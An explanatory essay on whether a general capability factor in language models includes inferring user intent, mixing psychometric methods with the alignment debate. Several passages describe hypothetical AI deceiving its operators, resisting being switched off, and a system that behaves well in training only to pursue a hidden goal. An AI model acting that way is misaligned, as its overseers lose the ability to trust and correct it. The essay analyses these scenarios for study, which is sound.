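# Whether a General Capability Factor in Language Models Includes Inferring Human Intent

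## What a general factor is and what inferring intent means

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A general capability factor is a single statistical variable that summarises this tendency by accounting for much of the shared variation in models' scores across many tests. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

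If the general factor includes skill at working out what people mean, a model that gets better at mathematics or programming should usually also get better at understanding what its user wants. Otherwise, its technical skill could far exceed that understanding. This matters for AI safety because some people expect any system capable enough to be dangerous to understand what its users asked it to do. If they are right, a powerful system is unlikely to do damage by misreading an instruction.

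### What a request leaves out

Suppose someone writes to an AI assistant that can read their calendar and send email: "Can you move my dentist appointment? Thursday's no good."

Taken literally, the person is asking whether the assistant can do something and complaining about a day of the week, so "Yes" would be a complete answer. But the person wants the assistant to rebook the appointment for another day. They also have constraints they didn't state: the new time shouldn't clash with anything in the calendar, the dentist should be the same one, and the assistant shouldn't give up the old slot before it has a new one. The person also has a longer-term goal, perhaps to have a toothache treated before a holiday, in which case an appointment two months away would meet the request as worded but come too late.

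Intent inference is working out what a person wants or means from what they say and from the situation, including what they leave unsaid. It overlaps with two older ideas, pragmatics and theory of mind, but is not quite the same as either. In linguistics, pragmatics covers the part of language understanding that goes beyond literal meaning, such as recognising irony, hints and indirect requests like "Can you move…?". Hearing that question as a request takes little more than familiarity with English, but seeing that the person would hate to lose the old slot takes some idea of what they want. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Someone can use it when nobody has requested anything, for example to predict where a friend will look for lost keys, a standard sort of theory-of-mind problem.

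An underspecified request omits information needed to do what the person wants, and that information can't always be inferred from the situation. The calendar shows which times clash, but it probably doesn't show whether the person would accept a different dentist at the same practice. In that case, the sensible thing is to ask.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, formalize part of this. In their example, a traveller in an airport might, for the same purpose, ask for a faster way to Terminal B, complain about the distance and ask for shortcuts, or ask the way to the gate for a particular flight. They write $\tau(p)$ for the intent behind a prompt $p$ (the text a user gives the model) and $\pi(\cdot\mid p)$ for the distribution of the model's responses to it, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. They define a model as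 comprehending intent if $\pi(\cdot\mid p_i)=\pi(\cdot\mid p_j)$ whenever $\tau(p_i)=\tau(p_j)$, and the two distributions differ whenever the intents differ. Because exact equality is a demanding standard, they also give a looser version in which an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and which answers are equally good, so that "three" and "3" count as the same reply.

Kunievsky and Evans stress that this tests consistency rather than correctness. An assistant that cancelled every appointment its users wanted moved, and moved every appointment they wanted cancelled, would satisfy both conditions. Their "intent" is also narrower than the everyday word. They treat a question about a coin toss and a question about the sign of a random number as having the same intent, because each calls for a 1 or a 0 with even odds. Robustness to wording is still a necessary part of inferring intent,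 because an assistant that understands the dentist message in only one phrasing has little of the skill.

### Inferring, using the inference, and being disposed to act on it

Now suppose the assistant rebooks the dentist appointment for Tuesday at ten, which conflicts with a meeting. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The assistant may have failed to infer that the person would mind the clash. Or it may have made the inference but not used it. It might answer "no" when asked directly whether its user would want an appointment during a meeting, yet in the middle of a long task with a booking form and thirty emails, that knowledge has no effect on which slot it picks. A third possibility is that the assistant can infer the constraint and use it but isn't disposed to, perhaps because its training rewarded finished bookings and picking the first free slot is the fastest way to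 finish one. The person sees the same clash on Tuesday in each case, but the fixes would be quite different. The concern about more capable systems would differ too, since more capability might well fix a failure to infer but do nothing about a disposition.

Psychologists make a related distinction between cognitive tests and personality tests. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological measurement to models, describes cognitive tests as measures of speed or accuracy, where a higher score means better performance, and personality tests as measures of typical behaviour, such as a tendency to react in a certain way. Benchmarks of mathematics or programming are cognitive tests. A factor extracted from them can provide evidence about whether a model infers intent and, if the tasks require it, whether the model uses the inference.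 It provides very little information about what the model tends to do when nobody is marking the answer.

### Correlation and Spearman's schoolchildren

The evidence about general factors consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. At 1, the scores on one test exactly determine the scores on the other, and at 0, a straight-line relationship can't be used to predict one from the other.

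It is easy to read too much into intermediate correlations. Models two standard deviations above average in mathematics are in roughly the top 2%. If mathematics correlates at 0.8 with another test, these models' expected score on that test is 1.6 standard deviations above average, and only about one in 260 of them falls below average, assuming bell-shaped distributions. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected score drops to 1.0 standard deviation above average, and about one in eight falls below average. A correlation of 0.5 is substantial, but it still allows for plenty of models that are excellent at one thing and mediocre at the other.

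The idea of a general factor comes from research on people. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman reported experiments on 123 people: village schoolchildren in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured how finely they could distinguish musical pitches, shades of grey, or small weights, though not everyone took every test. He then compared the children's results with several gradings of intelligence, including exam rank, exam rank adjusted for age, teachers' impressions of brightness, and common sense outside school.

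At the preparatory school, every pair of abilities correlated positively. The four school subjects (classics, French, English and mathematics) correlated with one another at around 0.7 on average. Pitch discrimination correlated with classics at 0.66 and with mathematics at 0.45, while musical talent correlated with them at 0.63 and 0.51 respectively. Psychologists now call a set of tests analyzed together a battery. When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, they call the pattern a positive manifold.

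Spearman also noticed an ordering. Classics had the highest correlations, then French, then English, then mathematics, almost regardless of which other ability he compared them with. A single common variable would produce exactly this. Suppose each test depends on one shared variable and otherwise on things peculiar to itself, and call the correlation between a test and the shared variable its loading, $\lambda$. Then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings,

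$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j,$$

so a test with a high loading correlates well with everything and a test with a low loading correlates poorly with everything. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance which the factor accounts for. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity have one fundamental function "(or group of functions)" in common. He put the influence of this function, relative to whatever was specific to the activity, anywhere from 15 to 1 down to 1 to 4. The typical result in people since then is more modest than his most striking figures: Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share of variance for the leading component of a human test battery at 40–60%.

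### Four tests and one factor

In a hypothetical battery, language models take tests of mathematics, coding, strategy and intent inference. The mathematics and coding tests represent technical skill, which is performance on mathematics, science and programming tasks. The strategy test represents strategic skill, which is performance on tasks where success depends on planning around what other agents will do. Scores on the mathematics, coding and strategy tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, and each correlates at 0.5 with the intent inference score.

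| | Mathematics | Coding | Strategy | Intent | Loading on first component | Share of variance in the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Strategy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Intent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 48% |

The last two columns come from principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales every test to have variance 1, so that the battery has a total variance of 4, and then looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and its variance is called an eigenvalue. Since the first three tests are interchangeable here, they all get the same weight $a$, and intent gets some other weight $b$. The weights and the eigenvalue $\mu$ have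 to satisfy

$$2.6a+0.5b=\mu a,\qquad 1.5a+b=\mu b,$$

which gives $\mu^2-3.6\mu+1.85=0$. The larger solution is $\mu=2.98$, and 2.98 out of 4 is 74% of the total variance. The weights come out at 0.53 and 0.40.

To turn a weight into a loading, multiply it by the square root of the eigenvalue, a rule that *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis*, a methods paper from metabolite research, derives for the general case. That gives 0.91 for each of the first three tests and 0.69 for intent. (Some authors use the word "loading" for the raw weight. The "loadings" of 0.44 to 0.46 that Krakauer gives for a five-benchmark battery look feeble and in fact correspond to correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.)

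So the general factor is strong and every test loads substantially on it, but 52% of the variance in the intent test lies outside it. All of that 52% is in the second component, which has an eigenvalue of 0.62. A common rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1. An analyst who followed it would correctly report one general factor that explains 74% of the total variance, but would discard over half of the variance between models in inferring intent.

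Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it models each score as a loading times a hidden variable plus a remainder specific to that test, and it is fitted to reproduce only the correlations between tests. One factor reproduces this table exactly, with loadings of 0.89 for the first three tests and 0.56 for intent ($0.89\times0.89=0.8$ and $0.89\times0.56=0.5$, up to rounding). The share of intent variance outside the factor is 69%, which is higher than the share outside the principal component, even though the data are the same. A principal component is a sum that includes the intent test itself, so the test correlates with it partly by correlating with itself, and this effect is noticeable with only four tests.

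Some of the variance in the 52% and 69% figures may be noise, so neither should be read as the size of a separate skill. Spearman had a correction for such noise and tested it on target shooting. A man and a woman each shot several rounds at a series of numbered bands. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by $\sqrt{0.74\times0.36}$ gives 1.00, as expected, since both had aimed at the same bands. Similarly, if a rerun of the intent test correlated with the original at only 0.5 while the other tests were perfectly repeatable, the corrected correlation between intent and mathematics would be 0.71.

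Besides noise, a test's scores can reflect repeatable quirks of format that have nothing to do with intent. A second intent test, built differently, can help rule this out. If each test correlated at 0.56 with the general factor and they shared nothing else, they would correlate with each other at $0.56\times0.56$, or about 0.31. If they correlated at 0.8, something beyond the general factor would link them, and a distinct skill of intent inference would be the obvious candidate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, states the general principle that tests of one ability should agree with each other, and more than they agree with tests of something else. If every benchmark correlated equally with every other, we would have no grounds for claiming a separate mathematical ability or a separate ability to infer intent.

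Factor analysis comes in several forms. In an exploratory analysis, as Kearns explains, the data determine every loading, and the researcher then has to interpret whatever factors emerge. In a confirmatory analysis the researcher decides beforehand which tests may depend on which factors, by fixing the other loadings at zero, and checks how well that structure fits. One such structure is the bifactor model, in which each test item depends on one general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fit it alongside five rival structures to benchmark items from more than 4,000 models. For model $i$ and item $j$ of benchmark $k$ it reads

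$$y_{ikj}=\lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\,g_i+\lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\,f_{ik}+\epsilon_{ikj},$$

where $g_i$ is the model's standing on the general factor, $f_{ik}$ its standing on the factor specific to that benchmark, and $\epsilon$ is error. The specific factors are uncorrelated with $g$ and with each other. For a benchmark of intent inference, the interesting thing would be how the items divide between the two loadings.

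### When everything improves at once

Language models come in generations, and newer ones are better at almost everything. That alone can manufacture a general factor.

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts. One is the progress of its generation, which is the same for both tests and has variance 4 across the pooled data. The other is independent for each test and has variance 1. Each test then has variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Within a single generation, only the independent parts vary, so the correlation is 0. The first principal component explains 90% of the variance in the pooled data but 50% within a generation, which is the minimum for two tests. Being good at one test does not make a model good at the other, and the pooled scores correlate only because both depend on the model's generation.

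Real data are less extreme. Krakauer analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, which alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. When he repeated the analysis on what was left over, the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. So time inflates the factor but doesn't create it, at least in this small sample, although a straight line can remove only steady progress.

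Release date is one of several background variables, and size is another. Kearns argues that size dominates benchmark scores so thoroughly that a supposed capability factor can end up as a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models have published design details, which human test-takers lack. Observational scaling studies use these details to relate the scores of released models to their size, training compute (the amount of computation that went into training) or tuning, without training new models. The tuning of most interest is instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses.

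Controlling for a background variable can also raise a correlation. Spearman found that the preparatory-school boys' pitch discrimination correlated 0.45 with their rank in school before he controlled for age and 0.69 after, because the older boys ranked higher but were no better at telling pitches apart.

Whether to control for time or model size depends on the question. The pooled correlation is a reasonable basis for guessing about next year's models as long as developers keep improving both skills together, but it is a poor guide to what happens if they stop, or to whether training a model on mathematics will by itself make it better at inferring what people intend.

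### What a factor leaves open

A factor describes only the tests in its battery. If the battery contains no test of intent inference, a large general factor is no evidence about intent inference either way. Even when the skill is represented, its loading depends on the company it keeps. Keep the correlations from the four-test example (0.8 between tests of the same kind, 0.5 between an intent test and any other) and change only how many of each kind go in:

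| Battery | Variance in first component | Loading of intent tests | Loading of the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three technical or strategic tests, one intent test | 74% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Three of each | 68% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One technical test, three intent tests | 74% | 0.91 | 0.69 |

With three intent tests and one mathematics test, the "general" factor mostly measures intent inference, and mathematics looks like the outlier. The relation between the two skills is the same in every row. Benchmark collections are weighted heavily towards knowledge, mathematics and code, so the general factor computed from them is too.

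A general factor describes differences between models, not the mechanisms inside any one of them. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the further claim that a single capacity causes it, and lists theories of human intelligence that accept the regularity but reject that cause. Tests may overlap because each draws on a sample of the same many small processes, or skills may reinforce one another as they develop. Either will produce a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively, without a single underlying capacity. Among models there are other possible causes, such as training on much the same internet text. A shared mechanism may also fail to produce a correlation. If every model in a sample parsed requests perfectly, scores on that test wouldn't vary and so couldn't correlate with scores on any other test, even if the same mechanism did both the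 parsing and the mathematics.

A high correlation between two skills does not fix the level of either. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90% on a mathematics test and 12, 14, 16 and 18% on a test of inferring intent. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the best model gets 82% of the intent questions wrong. If every intent score were 75 points higher, the correlation would still be 1, but every model would be close to reliable. The expectation about dangerous systems concerns levels, because it is about how well a system infers intent by the time it has enough technical skill to cause serious harm. A capability profile lists a system's estimated levels on several distinct abilities, so it keeps the information that a correlation discards. People in the field often call an uneven profile jagged.

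## The argument that capable systems will grasp what people mean

The expectation that a dangerous AI system would understand its instructions rests on an argument that people rarely write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system that could do catastrophic harm while people tried to stop it must be highly capable.
2. High capability is general. A system that excels at some demanding tasks will be good at most others.
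3. General capability includes reading human intent.
4. So a dangerous system will know what people meant by their instructions.

Many people want the stronger conclusion that the system will *do* what they meant. That takes another premise:

5. A system that knows what people meant will use that knowledge and be disposed to act on it.

Nothing in the first four steps supports this. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises, a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so good goals won't appear by themselves as systems get smarter. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of very advanced AI, made the same point in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In his example, someone asks a genie to fulfil their values and gets a heap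 of ashes. Bensinger's explanation is that the genie understood the wish, perhaps better than the person who made it, but had goals of its own that didn't include granting the wish as meant. He offers this as an alternative to the more obvious explanations, that the genie was too stupid, too weak or malicious. He therefore accepts that a superintelligence (a system far smarter than any human) would know what people meant, but denies that it must care.

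The premises about danger and generality also have problems. A system that did one harmful thing extremely well, such as designing pathogens on request, could be dangerous without being good at much else. The argument covers only systems that would have to overcome human resistance. Generality also comes in degrees. If technical skill and intent inference are only moderately correlated, a model could excel at the first and be mediocre at the second. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that any model understands people well.

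Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether general capability includes inferring intent. People have at least four separate reasons for thinking it does, and these reasons lead to different predictions about models' scores.

### Too clever to misread "make humans happy"

In several well-known scenarios, an AI system pursues a badly specified goal with disastrous results. One system aims to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described another that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces, becomes superintelligent, and covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this system would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

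Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) turns the objection into an argument about consistency. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent system would know its reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error and it carries on anyway, it is treating that conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. A longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that if the system can ignore such a large inconsistency once, it has probably been doing so all along, in which case it could hardly have become superintelligent.

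Loosemore claims that an AI that was grossly incoherent about one subject wouldn't be brilliant at everything else. He distinguishes this from the cruder argument that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous.

Loosemore's argument is plausible for mistaken beliefs, but the system with the dopamine drip needn't have any. Suppose the programmers wrote down one definition of benevolence, B001, but wanted another, B002. As one reader of Loosemore's essay replied, a system whose goal is to maximize B001 can know this and still pursue that goal. Its plan is an error by the programmers' standards, but it doesn't contradict anything the system believes. So the argument is decent support for the claim that such a system would understand what the programmers meant, but much weaker support for the claim that it would obey.

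Loosemore answers that designers can add code that checks each plan against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the system might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a system that has to check before acting would do the rewiring before asking about it. It would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, and they needn't. That seems a fair reply to the example, but it relies on the designers, not the system's intelligence, to get the check and the ranking right.

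If Loosemore is right about understanding, no model that can outplan people should grossly misread plain requests. A model could still infer intent well and plan poorly. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Melanie Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user had been trying to type. It worked surprisingly often, though nobody would have called that machine generally capable. Because the prediction is only about gross errors, it requires only that models with strong strategic skill reach a minimum level of intent inference. Above that level, the two skills could be nearly uncorrelated.

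A model that regularly outmanoeuvres skilled people in negotiations, for example, but can't work out everyday requests that most adults find obvious would be evidence against Loosemore's claim. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but bad at working out requests would also be a problem for his claim. In both cases, the model must fail because it can't infer what the person wanted. If it can correctly state what the person wanted but does something else, that doesn't count against his claim about understanding.

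### Outwitting people takes a model of them

To deceive its operators, talk someone into giving it access to a network, or stop people from switching it off, a dangerous system would have to predict what people will believe and how they will react. Those predictions would also help it work out what people mean, which is another reason to expect capable systems to understand us. Yudkowsky accepts this part of the argument. He has said that at no point since 1996 did he expect a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of.

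Bensinger argues more generally that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, because the system's predictions fail. A weakness in reasoning that makes human psychology hard to learn will probably also cause trouble in economics and biochemistry. If so, a general capability factor should include understanding people for much the same reason that it includes understanding chemistry.

Still, a system can outplan people without modelling them. A chess program can beat any human player without representing what that player wants. A video recommender can hold people's attention using click statistics. Predicting what someone will do also isn't quite the same as understanding what they are asking for. A salesman may know exactly which pitch will get a customer to sign and have little idea what the customer would have chosen without pressure.

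If this reasoning is right, intent inference should correlate more with strategic skill than with technical skill. The correlation with strategic skill should remain after an analyst removes the general factor. It should be clearest for tasks that depend on reading particular people, such as negotiating or bluffing, and weaker for games where a player can calculate the best move. It would count against the idea if models that excel at negotiation or deception were no better at inferring intent than other models with the same technical skill.

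A system that did damage by technical means, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid, might not need to model people much. The argument would then give no reason to expect the system to understand them, and its technical skill would be the only evidence available.

### Concepts learned from human text

Both arguments are meant to apply to AI systems of any design. A more specific argument applies to language models, because they begin by learning to predict text that people wrote.

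In an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith argues that training on human text plausibly gives models many quite human-like concepts. To predict such text well, a model has to learn early in its development what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty". Developers who want a model to be honest can therefore start from a concept of honesty it already has. Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made humans directly motivated by inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, partly through relatives) because until recently no human had that concept.

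Carlsmith grants that a model can know what a concept means without being motivated by it, as in the example of the genie. But he thinks that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives. He also points out that fairly basic training methods have produced quite well-behaved models, including in situations somewhat unlike their training. He says that people who count a model's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its good behaviour as evidence to the contrary.

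He finds it plausible that the motives of current and future models would look very strange if we understood them, but his main reason for hope is that following instructions safely leaves more room for error than taking over the future on humanity's behalf. He compares these models to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though people can fool them with pictures that would never fool a human. If that's right, how well a system must infer intent depends a great deal on what people use it for.

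On Carlsmith's account, fairly small models should have a good deal of skill at inferring intent, and they should acquire it before they can do hard mathematics. The skill should depend on exposure to human text, so later intensive training on mathematics and code may raise a model's technical scores without improving its intent inference at all. The correlation between technical ability and intent inference could therefore be modest, and much of the variance in intent inference could lie outside the general factor, even if every technically brilliant language model understood people fairly well. This supports the conclusion that a dangerous system will know what people meant, but it explains that knowledge by exposure to human text rather than by the general factor.

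The clearest evidence against the argument would be language models that were trained on most of the internet and mastered difficult mathematics before they could handle ordinary hints and indirect requests. A subtler problem is that a model can have a concept without applying it. It might define helpfulness flawlessly and still fail to infer that a person who wants to move a dentist appointment would hate to lose the old slot. Tests of moral vocabulary are therefore weak evidence about whether models infer intent. The argument also barely applies to systems that learn mainly from something other than human text.

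### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett based his argument on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. He wrote that it was already pretty good at telling good outcomes from bad ones, and that it generally did what its users intended even when their literal words meant something else. Both his position and that of the people he was arguing with are easy to misread.

Barnett distinguishes three achievements: a system understanding human values, developers having an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards, and a system caring about maximizing that function. Understanding doesn't give developers the function, since a system that understands human values could lie about them or keep quiet. People at MIRI called the problem of obtaining the function "value identification" or "value specification" and described it as hard.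 Barnett claims that GPT-4 came close to providing the function, because a developer could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's, at least in text. He concludes that specifying values is turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also did not claim that MIRI had predicted AI systems wouldn't understand them, and he asked readers not to interpret his post that way.

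Some of MIRI's own examples are easy to misread this way. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron as a pretty realistic depiction of AI, as fiction goes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies come true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user specifies a large distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. To get her out alive, unhurt and not traumatised, the user would have to keep adding clauses until the wish contained more or less everything they value.

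The Outcome Pump story is about how complicated human values are, though it's easy to read it as being about a machine that doesn't understand people. Yudkowsky pointed out in a note he added in May 2024 that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and has no understanding that could fail. He says the complexity of human values matters because of what someone would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, and has no bearing on what the superintelligence could predict.

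His reply to Barnett relies on the same distinction, between getting human values into a system's predictions and getting them into its preferences. He argues that success at the first helps with the second only as much as smooth ball bearings would help with building a perpetual motion machine, because prediction is not the obstacle. The complexity of values makes the second task harder, since there is more to transfer and so more that can go wrong.

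Soares didn't dispute that GPT-4 could answer moral questions about as well as ordinary people. He recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, which is nearly a prediction that this kind of understanding belongs to the general factor. He thinks the hard part of specifying values is picking out a concept that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can, not knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He argues that what people value depends on how they would reflect and settle their inner conflicts, and that their answers to dilemmas don't contain this information. He also estimates that choosing a goal is less than a fifth of the whole problem, and that most of the rest is being able to aim a system at any chosen goal.

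The two sides largely agree about what GPT-4 could understand but disagree about how much that understanding helps with alignment. One objection to Barnett was that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this makes alignment much easier. The reply was that the stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and draw on all of its knowledge. That does seem to make a language model a better adviser than the stranger, but it doesn't explain what would make the system follow the advice.

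One model's performance is little evidence about a general factor, since a correlation needs many models. Barnett's prediction is instead about how well models will perform. He expected the remaining bugs to mostly disappear in the next generation of models, and he challenged Soares to name something in this area that people can do and models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares offered a strange but fairly concrete test, which was to ask a model that has read nothing written after 1990 what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to come up with the kind of indirect answer that people in his field have proposed, in which the machine works out what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

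If later models had far greater technical skill than GPT-4 but misjudged what users want in ordinary requests about as often, that would be strong evidence against Barnett's expectation. High scores on moral dilemmas wouldn't offset this evidence, because a written dilemma usually lists the considerations that matter, while an assistant responding to a request has to notice them itself.

### A good programmer first, a good psychologist later

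Bensinger also challenges the premise that capability includes reading intent, at least for systems short of superintelligence. He imagines developers who build an early system, or seed, which then rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent. The seed has to be good at programming, but it doesn't need to be good at moral psychology. He argues that rewriting software productively and extrapolating humanity's true preferences perfectly are different skills, and that humans have only the first. The final system will have both, but by then its goals will have grown from the developers' imperfect instructions, and it will have no motive to replace them with the goals the developers meant.

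Bensinger thus expects the most capable systems to be good at both programming and inferring intent, but he denies that the two skills must improve together. His view predicts that there will be models of intermediate capability that program very well but infer intent poorly, a pattern that Loosemore rules out for the most capable systems. Bensinger also suggests that working out what people mean may be "ten thousand heterogeneous problems" rather than one. If so, tests of irony, indirect requests and unstated constraints should correlate only weakly with each other after controlling for the general factor, and no single score could represent them all. High correlations at every level of capability, both among the intent tests and between them and programming, would be evidence against his view.

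Bensinger's comparison is lopsided. It sets ordinary competence at programming beside *perfect* knowledge of what humanity wants, and people can program without having that knowledge. Understanding a user who wants an appointment moved requires much less of it. The seed AI he imagines is also quite unlike a language model, which absorbs an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to be an expert programmer. People at MIRI have acknowledged that they didn't expect AI to get as good at language as GPT-4 before it could match humans at science. If anything, events have happened in the reverse of the order in the essay. Bensinger's point survives only as the possibility that programming skill overtakes understanding later, once developers put most of their effort into improving that skill.

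### Could a system reason its way to what was meant?

None of this shows that a system which knows what people meant will act on it. Bensinger thinks that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, whereas bad preferences don't make a system any worse at a subject like astronomy. One critic answered that this depends on the training, because if developers reward good conduct in half of the training examples, training penalizes wrong preferences as much as wrong beliefs. Bensinger responded by imagining a system that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and believes that pleasing its programmers is the best way to do so. It would behave as well in training as a system with the intended goal, so training wouldn't select against it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone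 Dies*. They argue that alignment isn't a single scale, so a system that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to supply the missing premise. He begins with a stock example of a dangerous superintelligence, the system that wants to maximize paperclips. Even this goal is too vague to program in advance, because it leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips too flimsy to hold paper. A system with a goal of any complexity will therefore have to learn the details.

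Petersen argues that a system could learn its final goal by using coherence as the standard of correctness, looking for the version of the goal that fits best with its beliefs and other aims. Learning needs some such standard, but the standard then looks like the real final goal. Petersen thinks coherence avoids this problem because it is substantial enough to guide the reasoning but too formal to be a goal in its own right.

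Petersen then argues that coherence extends over time. He borrows the example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes, so she hires thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent doesn't work against its future self like this. For software that can copy and modify itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so a coherent system will cooperate with its successors too. Petersen himself adds that the reasoning also applies backwards, from a system to its designers. A system that directs its successors toward its own goals must see that its designers directed it toward theirs. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it will want useful paperclips, and useful paperclips require people with paper. The designers'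 goals are also tied to everyone else's, and he thinks that making all of these goals cohere is close to ethical reasoning.

The backward step looks like the weak one. A system can protect its goals from future change without adopting the purposes of whoever made it. MIRI's researchers often point out that people do not give up contraception when they learn what natural selection "intended" sex for. Evolution has no intentions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that knowing where a motive came from needn't change it. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also exempts goals simple enough to need no learning. If a precise specification of alloy, shape and size could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

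Petersen's argument is about which goals a system adopts, so tests of ability can't confirm or refute it. A relevant test would compare what a model can say its user meant with what the model then does. If his reasoning already applied to current models, the two should match more closely as models become more capable, and a capable model that states the intent correctly but acts against it, as some do, would be evidence against his argument.

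## Factor analyses of standard benchmark scores

Since 2023, several researchers have run factor analyses on language models, nearly always using already published scores. This takes little work, but it means that nobody picked the tests with intent inference in mind. What the analyses can show about intent inference therefore depends heavily on how closely the available benchmarks happen to measure it.

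### Three factors, one of them called comprehension

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, all older than GPT-4, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language tests. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, they chose three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Together these account for 82% of the variance. The reasoning factor includes mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles, while language modelling consists mainly of tasks in which a model predicts the next piece of a text.

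The comprehension factor sounds as if it might have something to do with intent. These tasks have the highest loadings on it:

| Task | Loading on comprehension |
|---|---|
| Summarising BBC articles | 0.91 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 0.88 |
| Answering questions about a book or film script | 0.86 |
| Summarising other news stories | 0.85 |
| Judging whether a film review is favourable | 0.84 |
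| Recalling facts | 0.82 |

The tasks behind this factor mostly require knowing facts or finding information in a text. Judging a review does require recognising the writer's attitude, and some questions about a script probably require working out why a character did something. But none of the 27 tasks was designed to test understanding of hints, unstated wishes or false beliefs, so the factor is closer to reading comprehension than to inferring intent.

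Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.73. All six models that scored above average on reasoning were also well above average on comprehension, but ten others were above average on comprehension and below average on reasoning. The model with the highest comprehension score, a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 0.50 on reasoning, where the highest score was 3.58. If intent inference followed the same pattern as comprehension, a moderate correlation would be less worrying than it looks, because the models that departed from the trend would mostly be good at understanding people and bad at mathematics.

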